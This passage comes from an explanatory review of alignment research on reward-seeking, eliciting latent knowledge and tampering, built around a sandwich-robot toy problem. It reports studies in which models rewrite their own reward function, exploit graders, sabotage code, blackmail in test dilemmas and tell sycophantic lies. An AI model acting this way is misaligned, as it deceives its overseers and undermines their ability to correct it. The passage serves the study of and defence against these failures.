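where $\pi$ is how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning, $\bar A$ is its average advantage in reward, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A companion equation predicts how much the reward itself will rise. After the developers fitted the constant on one run, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. They used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting. These are much simpler traits than reward-seeking, but the result suggests that developers can sometimes predict what training will amplify before they start.

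Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since published a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework, called trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about what training favours, which have so far been mostly qualitative. The team checked the framework on several models and training pipelines. Developers could use it to identify which pressure is spreading an unwanted trait and then remove the cause.

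The starting point affects the outcome in both the Beam equation and the toy model. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine which strategy it ends up with. Two developers could therefore use the same rewards and get agents with different motives.

### Other motives that fit the same rewards

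Even a large grader gap does not show what an agent ultimately wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is one simple goal that works throughout training and needs no further plan. The same reasons apply equally to several similar motives, in which the agent wants something else closely tied to whether training keeps a behaviour.

An agent might want a high reward for the whole attempt, which is the usual picture of a reward-seeker. It might instead want each action to be followed by as much reward as possible, whatever becomes of its other actions. The relevant quantity for an action at step $t$ is its return,

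$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. When the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is 1, every action has the same return, equal to the reward for the attempt. The two agents then behave identically. Or an agent might want influence, in the sense of being the version that its developers keep and put to use. A sandwich robot of this sort makes good sandwiches because robots that make bad ones get replaced.

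These motives lead to different behaviour later. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully give an agent control of its own training inside a sealed container. An agent that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum if it trusts the offer. An agent that wants influence would leave the reward alone, because it might be replaced if it took it. If developers discard every agent that maximizes its reward, they may therefore select for agents that want influence. An agent concerned only with the return on a single action may be safer, because it has little reason to cooperate with its own later actions on a long plan. Redwood suggests that MONA might produce such agents.

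The experiments with false documents can't distinguish these motives. Højmark and colleagues count an agent as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood also considers it possible that training produces a mix of narrower motives that together earn as much reward as any single goal, which is close to what Turner expects. Redwood does not think training is certain to produce reward-seeking or similar motives.

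### Consequences for the earlier views

The o3 results weaken Turner's original argument that an agent's values form before it knows about reward, though Turner had already withdrawn that argument for language models. The results also come closer to meeting Turner's test for a reward optimizer than one might expect. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the work done, it kept its promise 91% of the time and gave up a task it would otherwise have completed. But this was only one test, the documents used in it encouraged honesty, and the model did not try to interfere with the reward signal. The evidence fits well with the view of one reader of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, who doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but thinks reinforcement learning may make capable models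 at least partly into fitness-seekers.

This evidence gives some support to Cohen's prediction that capable learners will attend to the source of their reward. It doesn't test his further predictions that the agent will experiment on the reward channel and then take control of it. A model could go on pleasing a grader indefinitely without attempting to take control of the reward channel.

Reward-seeking is partly good news for those who rely on better ratings, since the late checkpoint became much more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An agent like that will do good work wherever it expects an accurate rating, but its good behaviour depends on that expectation. Good test scores also become less informative, and further training may teach the agent only what its raters check, unless developers can change what it learns from being rewarded. These results neither support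 nor undermine the proposals to define a goal over the agent's world-model, because nobody gave these models such a goal.

All of these measurements come from language models, mostly working on short programming problems. Such models have read a lot about graders and tests, and they can reason in words about what a grader will check. The policies that hovered in front of OpenAI's camera or opened the wrong drawer went wrong with no sign of that knowledge or reasoning. A robot built on a language model could start with both. Testing whether it seeks reward would require teaching two copies of it opposite beliefs about how the rater likes sandwiches cut, then checking whether each copy cuts the bread to match its belief.

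## Can the real outcome be told apart from its appearance inside a trained model?

Some proposals for giving an agent the right goal depend on what its network represents. Turner expects rewards to strengthen a concept of a sandwich that the network already has. Hibbard's design needs an algorithm that can find this concept in a learned world-model. Both proposals require the network to represent whether there is a sandwich separately from whether a person would think there is one. If developers could also locate the two representations, they could check the robot's prediction before it acts and reject any plan it expects to produce a fake sandwich.

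### What a person's "sandwich" refers to

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts by observing that people mostly value latent variables in their own world-models. Hibbard's concern for his unseen dogs is an example. People even care about things they will never find out, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago lived a happy life.

A latent variable belongs to a particular model and may have no counterpart outside it. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could fulfil this wish, and an AI with an accurate world-model would have no variable for the ghosts' happiness. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

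The designer can therefore have the agent plan with the person's world-model, which makes it inherit the person's mistakes and predict badly, or with a better model of its own, which may lack the variables the person cares about. Wentworth thinks some concepts, unlike "ghost", can carry over between very different world-models. An alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree helps to predict others. The same is true of sandwiches, so a robot that handles food will probably have some counterpart of "sandwich" in its world-model. It may also have a counterpart of "what people take for a sandwich".

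Confusing a real outcome with its appearance can have serious consequences. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from many possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves, but not to worlds where the pictures don't show the killings. The AI concludes that people mainly want mass killings to stay out of the news. Having people rank the AI's actions instead doesn't fix this, because they can't foresee everything an action would do, and some actions may not fit any concept they have.

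*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) suggests avoiding the translation. A capable world-model would contain a model of the robot's operator. Developers could find that model, work out which simple goals would make the operator's behaviour look intelligent, and give those goals to the planner. The goals would already refer to the agent's latent variables. However, this requires picking out one person's decision-making inside a neural network, which the paper concedes nobody knows how to do even in principle. The search might also pick out something else that resembles an agent with simple goals, such as a chess program or a thermometer.

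### Looking for the goal among the causes of an image

Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes a test of whether a learning algorithm can form a goal about the causes of a camera image and not about the image itself. The algorithm must meet five conditions:

- (a) It has a causal model of its environment.
- (b) It can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data.
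- (c) It can learn a goal concept and pursue it.
- (d) It has the potential ability to fake its own sense data or to make fake objects.
- (e) It pursues only the causal version of the goal, even when it could fool itself.

Conditions (b) and (d) rule out algorithms that would pass without having chosen the right goal, because they have no concept of "sandwich image" or no way to produce one. Yudkowsky would make the test harder by simulating a rater who makes regular mistakes and by adding ways to press the rating button that appear only after training.

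If the robot looks for its goal among the causes of the image, it can rule out a goal about pixels. But a wax sandwich could also cause the image, so the robot still needs a way to choose between concepts that fit the examples.

One way is to accept only plans that resemble the examples, as in the conservative system that Yudkowsky considered. The robot would reject a plan in which a little machine presses the button, because it is unlike any event that people labelled as good. The robot could do this without having to identify which concept people meant.

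The robot has to judge similarity by its own features, and these may place a fake closer to the examples than a real sandwich is, as with the map $\varphi$. Conservatism also limits what the robot can do. If the shop stops selling the usual bread, the robot may have no acceptable plan left, and in phase two of the toy problem it would ignore new and better ways to make sandwiches.

The other way is to ask the operator. The robot could look for a hypothetical case that its candidate concepts classify differently, describe it, and ask whether it counts. A single answer that a wax model doesn't count would eliminate every concept that includes wax models. Yudkowsky expects real experiments to produce false labels, so the case must stay hypothetical.

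Even a hypothetical question can mislead, because the robot might describe the wax model as "an object that looks and weighs exactly like a sandwich" and leave out the wax. People can answer usefully only if the description includes everything they would care about that the robot's world-model represents. Asking people therefore depends on being able to train a system to report honestly on its own world-model.

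### Two reporters with the same training record

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this question a research problem at the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. People judge predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video the second network scores highest.

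Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. But if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has stolen the real one, something in its internal state must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

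The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- **The direct translator** finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

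The table shows how each would answer the question "Is there a sandwich on the plate?"

| What is in front of the camera | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real sandwich | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An empty plate | No | No | Yes |
| A picture with a visible edge | No | No | Yes |
| A fake that nobody can detect | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people can supply a correct label, so they have the same training loss. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes, much as "button" predicted Yudkowsky's labels better than "strawberry". Like Taylor and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding more sensors.

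Developers might try to rule out the human simulator by rewarding some other property of the reporter. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to favour reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then answers as if it were real. Its answers vary greatly with the state but carry no information about hidden tampering.

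Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it is likely to.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. If a robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plate holds a sandwich, then "yes" is honest even if it turns out to be wrong. They prove two results about agents that perform optimally by the training objective:

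- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent will simulate the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the method has no preference among agents that perform equally well.

Friedl and colleagues set the pointers problem aside by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables. The ambiguity would therefore remain even if every human concept had an exact counterpart in the robot.

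The theorem about perfect evaluations does not rule out a solution, because real training favours some networks over others that perform equally well. Developers can also look inside a network instead of relying only on its behaviour. Experiments are needed to show whether either of these helps.

### The first experiments

Most of the experiments use probes, which are small classifiers, often just weighted sums, that read a network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce as it works). Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC. For a probe that detects fakes, this is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real case as more likely to be real than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

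*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) presents four sets of text problems in which several measurements could all be wrong at once. One set uses short computer programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault. Each program then measures how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In a typical fake, the robber has taken the diamond, but a hard rock remains and the protector has rewritten the vault's code to give the right shine and description.

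The team trained language models to predict the measurements. They had correct labels only for simple, trusted cases without tampering, and had to separate real successes from fakes in harder cases. The main methods were:

- **Training on trusted cases.** A probe learns what success looks like there, in the hope that this carries over to harder cases.
- **Looking for evidence of tampering.** A probe learns to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, as they do when someone fools the shine test but forgets the hardness test.
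- **Looking for strangeness.** A probe learns to tell trusted successes from apparent successes in the harder cases, in the hope that fakes look less like the trusted ones.
- **Erasing the measurements.** The team removes the direction in the activations that best separates good measurements from bad ones, then trains a probe on what is left.

A fifth method left some of the apparent successes out of one part of the model's training. The table summarises the results. The prediction score is the AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be good.

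| Task | Measurements | Prediction score | Separating real successes from fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.93 | Four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 0.91 | Three probing methods beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
| Properties of a text | Three features of a rewritten version | 0.75 | Looking for evidence of tampering worked best, but was well short of perfect |
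| Correctness of a program | Test cases | 0.80 | No method did much better than the baselines |

The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close the diamond results came to those of a model trained on the true answers. On the stories, probes trained only on trusted cases scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. Looking for evidence of tampering worked relatively well, but it is worrying that this method relies on failed attempts, such as a robot covering the camera but forgetting the scale. A more skilful robot would leave less evidence.

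Mallen, Brumley and colleagues got more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". When checking addition for "Bob", for example, the models accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 14 + 25 = 49. They then trained probes on questions containing "Alice" and tested them on those containing "Bob".

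They measured how far a probe closed the gap between Bob's wrong answers and Alice's right ones:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{probe's AUROC} - \text{AUROC of Bob's answers}}{\text{AUROC of Alice's answers} - \text{AUROC of Bob's answers}}.$$

The AUROCs for the two characters came from probes trained on each one's own answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%. The average AUROC on these hard questions was 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice, so recovering 75% of the gap corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.8. The correct answer was easiest to recover from the network's middle layers. Recovery was less predictable from the later layers, where the network prepares its output.

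Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flagged unusual activations, without training it on any of Bob's questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

These results show that a network can represent a right answer while giving a wrong one. But the models had learned both Alice's correct answers and Bob's mistakes, so their training encouraged them to represent both. A robot that learns from ratings gets no correct labels for fakes that fool everyone.

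### Later tests and their failures

Some of that success came from the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detector had learned to detect whether the question mentioned Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 that called for correct answers and 16 that called for mistakes, then tested detectors on unseen names. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On the non-arithmetic tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance.

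Probes for truth also transfer poorly between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they generally fail to transfer to new tasks, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, usually worked on the other four. It failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55. In these lies, the model changed its first answer to match a user who claimed to be an expert.

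This failure matters for the sandwich robot because, in a sycophantic lie, the truth differs from what a person believes. Further training may make this kind of lying more distinct from other kinds. Probes trained on other truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original text-prediction versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the versions trained to be chat assistants.

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of truth together, including sycophantic lies, and it did well on every one. So the network contained a general signal for truth, which a probe trained on one subject had missed. It is less clear whether the network uses that signal. Pushing the activations along the general signal's direction made the model slightly worse at choosing correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one subject made it better. A goal attached to the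 general direction might therefore have little connection to the concepts that guide the model's behaviour.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the ambiguity between the two reporters most clearly. In its experiment, a language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and learns from rewards to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

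At the network's last layer, that probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. In those conversations, the required answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe scores $1 - 0.006 = 0.994$ as a detector of the required answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model erased or hid the truth, and a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with a score of 1.000. The ally-only probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding about the middle of the network.

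The comparison is limited because the probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, and its training included correct labels for conversations with rivals. The secret bit was also written in the model's instructions, so the probe may just have detected a stored copy of it. A robot, by contrast, has to infer whether a sandwich is real, and Jayabahu found no model that deceived reliably when it had to infer the bit.

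Developers could create similar labels for the kitchen. One of them could put a wax sandwich on the plate and have an unsuspecting colleague rate it. The developer knows the sandwich is fake, so the example separates "sandwich" from "what the rater believes", but not from "what the people who set up the scene know". This last concept would be harder for the robot to exploit, but developers cannot create labelled examples of fakes they have not thought of.

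A probe can also stop working when the network changes. Jayabahu cites a study in which probes' average score outside the subject they were trained on fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though that training did not target the probes. If a robot continued to learn, developers would need to check its probe regularly, again using cases where they knew the truth.

### Asking the model in other ways

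Researchers can also try to uncover what a model is hiding by changing what they ask it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that give false answers on censored subjects. Three of the most capable models answered honestly less than 30% of the time by the paper's measure. Two methods that needed no access to the models' activations made them much more honest.

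In these cases, researchers already knew the secret and could check whether they had found it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a persona within the model to reveal what the model represents. This persona is also a reporter, so it too might learn to say what people would conclude.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to make use of bad ratings by telling the model how bad they were. In one experiment, a model judged a user's answer to a simple addition problem and earned some reward for agreeing even when the user was wrong. Each example was labelled with how much the evaluator favoured agreement. After training, the researchers gave the model a new label, for an evaluator who did not favour agreement at all.

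With this method, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% when trained without labels. Six of the nine training runs worked well, but in the other three the model kept its old habit. In another experiment, the labels raised the even-handedness of political answers from 49.8% to 64.8% after training on biased examples. The original model had scored 82.0% before any of that training.

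For the sandwich robot, the labels might describe a rater who sees one photograph, then a rater with two cameras, then a rater who cuts the sandwich open. Developers would then ask the robot to satisfy a rater who could not be fooled. It might make a real sandwich, or it might only try to satisfy a rater with a few more cameras. Developers could not tell from ordinary examples which it had learned to do.

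### Concepts that different minds might share

Telling truth from belief would be easier if the robot were guaranteed to share its developers' concept of a sandwich. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that would guarantee this. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables.

As an illustration, cut a sandwich in half and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be everything one could observe about each half. Let $\Lambda$ be a person's latent variable for what the sandwich is made of. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the halves to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

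$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Once someone knows that the sandwich is cheese on white bread, the holes in one half of the bread reveal nothing more about the other half. The other condition, redundancy, requires that either half alone be enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Now suppose a robot makes the same predictions about the halves but uses its own latent variable $\Lambda'$, which also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that $\Lambda'$ then determines $\Lambda$. Each half reveals the ingredients, so the halves share that information. Because $\Lambda'$ satisfies mediation, it must contain any information the halves share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only natural latents have this guarantee.

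The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always agree, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

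This is a good reason to expect a robot with an accurate model of food to represent what food is made of. But the theorem does not show that a natural latent exists in any given case, and what it covers depends on the observations. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are only two photographs of the outside of a sandwich, neither shows whether the sandwich is wax. "Real sandwich" then fails the redundancy condition, and the natural latent is closer to "looks like a sandwich". The theorem could help distinguish the two only if the robot had cut, weighed or tasted things, or learned from others who had.

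The guarantee also weakens when the agents' predictions are only nearly the same. *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* describes a cable carrying a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind. Yet the whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent is empty. In the replies, one reader doubts that the experiences of people and AI systems differ in this way.

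The mathematics is still developing. Lorell (2025) published a new proof of a related result after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the earlier one was wrong. The new proof uses a different measure of error.

Even where the theorem applies exactly, it guarantees only that some function maps the robot's latent variables to the person's. That function could be very complicated, and developers would still have to find it inside the network. The person's belief about what is on the plate might also be a natural latent, over the person's words and actions. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to match words to natural latents. If developers used labelled sandwiches to match them, they would again have to rule out every other concept that fits the labels.

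## Does learning not to tamper carry over to new abilities?

If developers can't find the concept "sandwich" inside the network, they could penalise the robot for every fake they can recognise and hope that it learns to avoid fakes in general, including ones that only a more capable robot could carry out. Arbital proposes this as a second approach to the toy problem.

### Widening the robot's actions in stages

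In the first phase of the scheme, the experimenter widens the agent's range of action several times, and each widening opens an easier way to get the reward $R$ without making a sandwich. The agent also receives an extra signal, $Q$, that indicates when it has earned its reward with a fake. In the second phase, the experimenter changes the algorithm, switches $Q$ off and keeps widening the range. The experimenter hopes the agent will avoid the new fakes and use its new abilities to make more sandwiches.

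The first widening might give the sandwich robot a printer, the second a block of wax, and the third a way to reach the rater's button. $Q$ marks all three tricks. The experimenter then turns $Q$ off and gives the robot a screwdriver. The robot could use it to open the computer and rewire the reward channel, a kind of tampering that its training did not cover.

The conditions that rule out trivial solutions to the toy problem apply here too, including the requirement that the agent can eventually interfere with $Q$. In the first phase, though, $Q$ can be perfectly reliable, which is easy to arrange in a simulator.

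At least four lessons would fit everything the robot experiences in the first phase. They lead to different behaviour later.

| What the robot learned | A new fake becomes possible after $Q$ is off | Someone else holds a picture of a sandwich in front of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the picture, the wax and the button | Uses the fake | Accepts the reward |
| Avoid whatever $Q$ will mark | Uses the fake once it notices that $Q$ is off | Accepts the reward |
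| Don't interfere with my own sensors or rater | Declines, if it recognises the fake as interference | Accepts the reward |
| There should be a sandwich on the plate | Declines | Makes a sandwich anyway |

In a remark on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky suspects that the scheme might produce only the third kind of robot, one that has learned to avoid interfering with its own sensors but not to direct its thoughts at anything in the environment. He would therefore put more trust in an agent that had identified the cause of its reward, especially if somebody else began to interfere with the button. But the scheme was closer to something people could already build. In the best case, an agent would learn to identify the cause because that is the simplest way to avoid all the fakes.

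Even the right lesson may not last if training continues on $R$. In the toy problem's invented figures, honest work earns the reward on 80% of tries and the fake on 95%. While $Q$ is on, an average penalty of more than 0.15 per faked try makes honest work the better choice. When $Q$ goes off, the fake regains its advantage. Let $f$ be the fraction of tries on which the robot uses the new fake. The selection equation used earlier for reward-seeking then gives

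$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 0.15\, f(1-f), \qquad z = \log\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

A robot that starts by faking 1% of its tries will fake half of them after about 720 units of time. If the first phase has lowered the starting rate to 0.1%, this takes about 6,750 units, roughly nine times as long. The restraint therefore delays the outcome but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the robot must never try the fake, or its training must stop following $R$. Arbital allows for the second option, since the experimenter changes the algorithm when $Q$ goes off, but does not specify the new algorithm.

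### An experiment with a tampering button

The closest experiment to the toy problem so far may be *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), which adds a way to tamper but has no equivalent of $Q$. Its agents learn in DoorKey, a small grid world where they must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. An extra reward, found by an automated search, helps them learn. New agents then train on the same task with one more action, a reset button that lets them tamper with the extra reward.

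The agents learned much less with the button. Their success score, measured over the whole of training, fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it, which was lower than the 0.286 scored by agents that got no extra reward. Yet the agents with the button collected slightly more of the extra reward, 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592, close to the maximum of 0.640.

The agents pressed the button more often than chance early in training, but in the last tenth they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for random choice. Their actions stayed much more random than those of agents without the button. This may be because the extra reward had become so easy to get that it no longer guided them towards the key and the door.

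In the toy problem's terms, the wider range of actions included a new way to fake success, and performance on the real task collapsed, much as Arbital predicted. But these agents had the button from the start of training, so they had no earlier habit of doing the real task to preserve, and nobody tried to teach them not to press it.

### Training away mild gaming

Researchers working on language models first studied the opposite question, whether a habit of faking carries over. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The early tasks rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear. The researchers then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which their training had not covered, and the models occasionally did so. Turner's figure of 8 in 33,000 trials comes from this experiment.

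They also tried to stop the tampering by retraining models not to game the earlier tasks and, in a separate attempt, by adding training to be harmless. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an independent review, notes that neither method eliminated the tampering. In terms of Arbital's scheme, the retraining marked the known fakes, but what the models learned did not fully carry over to a fake that the retraining had not covered.

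According to the review, this is weak evidence about ordinary training because the series of tasks was artificial and might not arise naturally. Such low rates also make it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. At a rate of 8 in 33,000, a developer would need more than 12,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The experiment measured how often the models tampered but did not test whether retraining made them better at the intended work.

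Other experiments suggest that faking spreads easily. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models trained on low-stakes examples of exploiting a grader. These models went on to exploit graders in new ways in new environments, and some also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading.

### Telling the model that an exploit is allowed

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread using tasks from the company's real training. They gave a model information about ways to exploit coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those exploits worked. The model learned to use the exploits. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, although the training had rewarded neither.

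One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to use training instructions that described the exploits as acceptable. The model still learned to exploit the tasks, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear. A plausible explanation is that the instructions change which thoughts come before the reward. Training then strengthens something like "I do what the instructions allow" instead of "I break rules when it benefits me", which would also support sabotage.

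A developer could likewise tell the sandwich robot that wax is acceptable in a particular kitchen. The robot would learn to serve wax there, but might not learn to deceive people elsewhere. That would limit the damage from a flawed rating without producing more real sandwiches. The robot would also get less practice making them, so it might do badly in a kitchen where wax was not allowed.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists inoculation prompting among several moderately promising ways to make reward-seeking less likely. It also recommends that developers tell models the truth about what training rewards, at least in a part of the prompt that models can learn to trust. Developers could then redirect a model that already seeks reward by describing a better reward, with little or no further training. Redwood warns that developers could not safely lie about the reward, because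 models that learn while they work would probably find out. The same approach could help a robot through phase two of the toy problem if developers could describe a reward that was no easier to fake than to earn.

### Examples, reasons and advice

The work on gaming leaves open whether a better way of teaching restraint would carry over further. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of teaching it, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

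Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes done such things. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that the models' safety training consisted mostly of conversations. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but not once the models could use tools and act on their own. This is a real case of learned restraint not fully carrying over to new abilities.

The obvious fix was to train on similar dilemmas, so the team generated about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined to misbehave and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table compares this with other kinds of training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

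| Extra training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI declines in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI declines and discusses its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the discussion of values, the team gave the AI extra instructions while it wrote the examples, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. They removed those instructions before training. The actions in the examples were the same as before, so most of the improvement must have come from the explanations.

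The advice data was even less like the test. The user, not the AI, was tempted to break a rule or evade oversight, and the AI only gave advice. Yet training on this data matched the best result from direct training with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

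In the sandwich example, the first kind of training would show the robot declining to use a picture, a wax model or the button. In the advice data, the robot would instead explain to a cook who was thinking of serving an inspector a wax sandwich why that would be wrong. The robot would see none of the tricks it might later be able to use.

Training on cases like the test also made the test less useful. This training lowered misbehaviour on the dilemmas but not on separate automated audits. The advice data, by contrast, improved results on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas.

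Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks targeting harmlessness, and behaviour continued to improve. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the tools were of no use there.

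Some of the restraint still depended on superficial details. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that a model does not fully identify with the character it has learned about.

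These experiments provide some of the best evidence that restraint can extend from one kind of situation to a very different one, but they fall short of Arbital's test. A model could pass the dilemmas by doing nothing, so a low rate of misbehaviour does not show that it became better at its job. The researchers also did not give the trained models new abilities or reward them for misbehaving. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it. Phase two of the toy problem is such an environment whenever training continues on $R$.

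### How far good behaviour spreads

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team now studies what causes particular failures and tries to predict how training will affect a model.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. AI agents looked for ways to train away ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, without a large loss of general ability. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and tested it by training a model for about half an hour. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits lasting several turns of conversation. They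 remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

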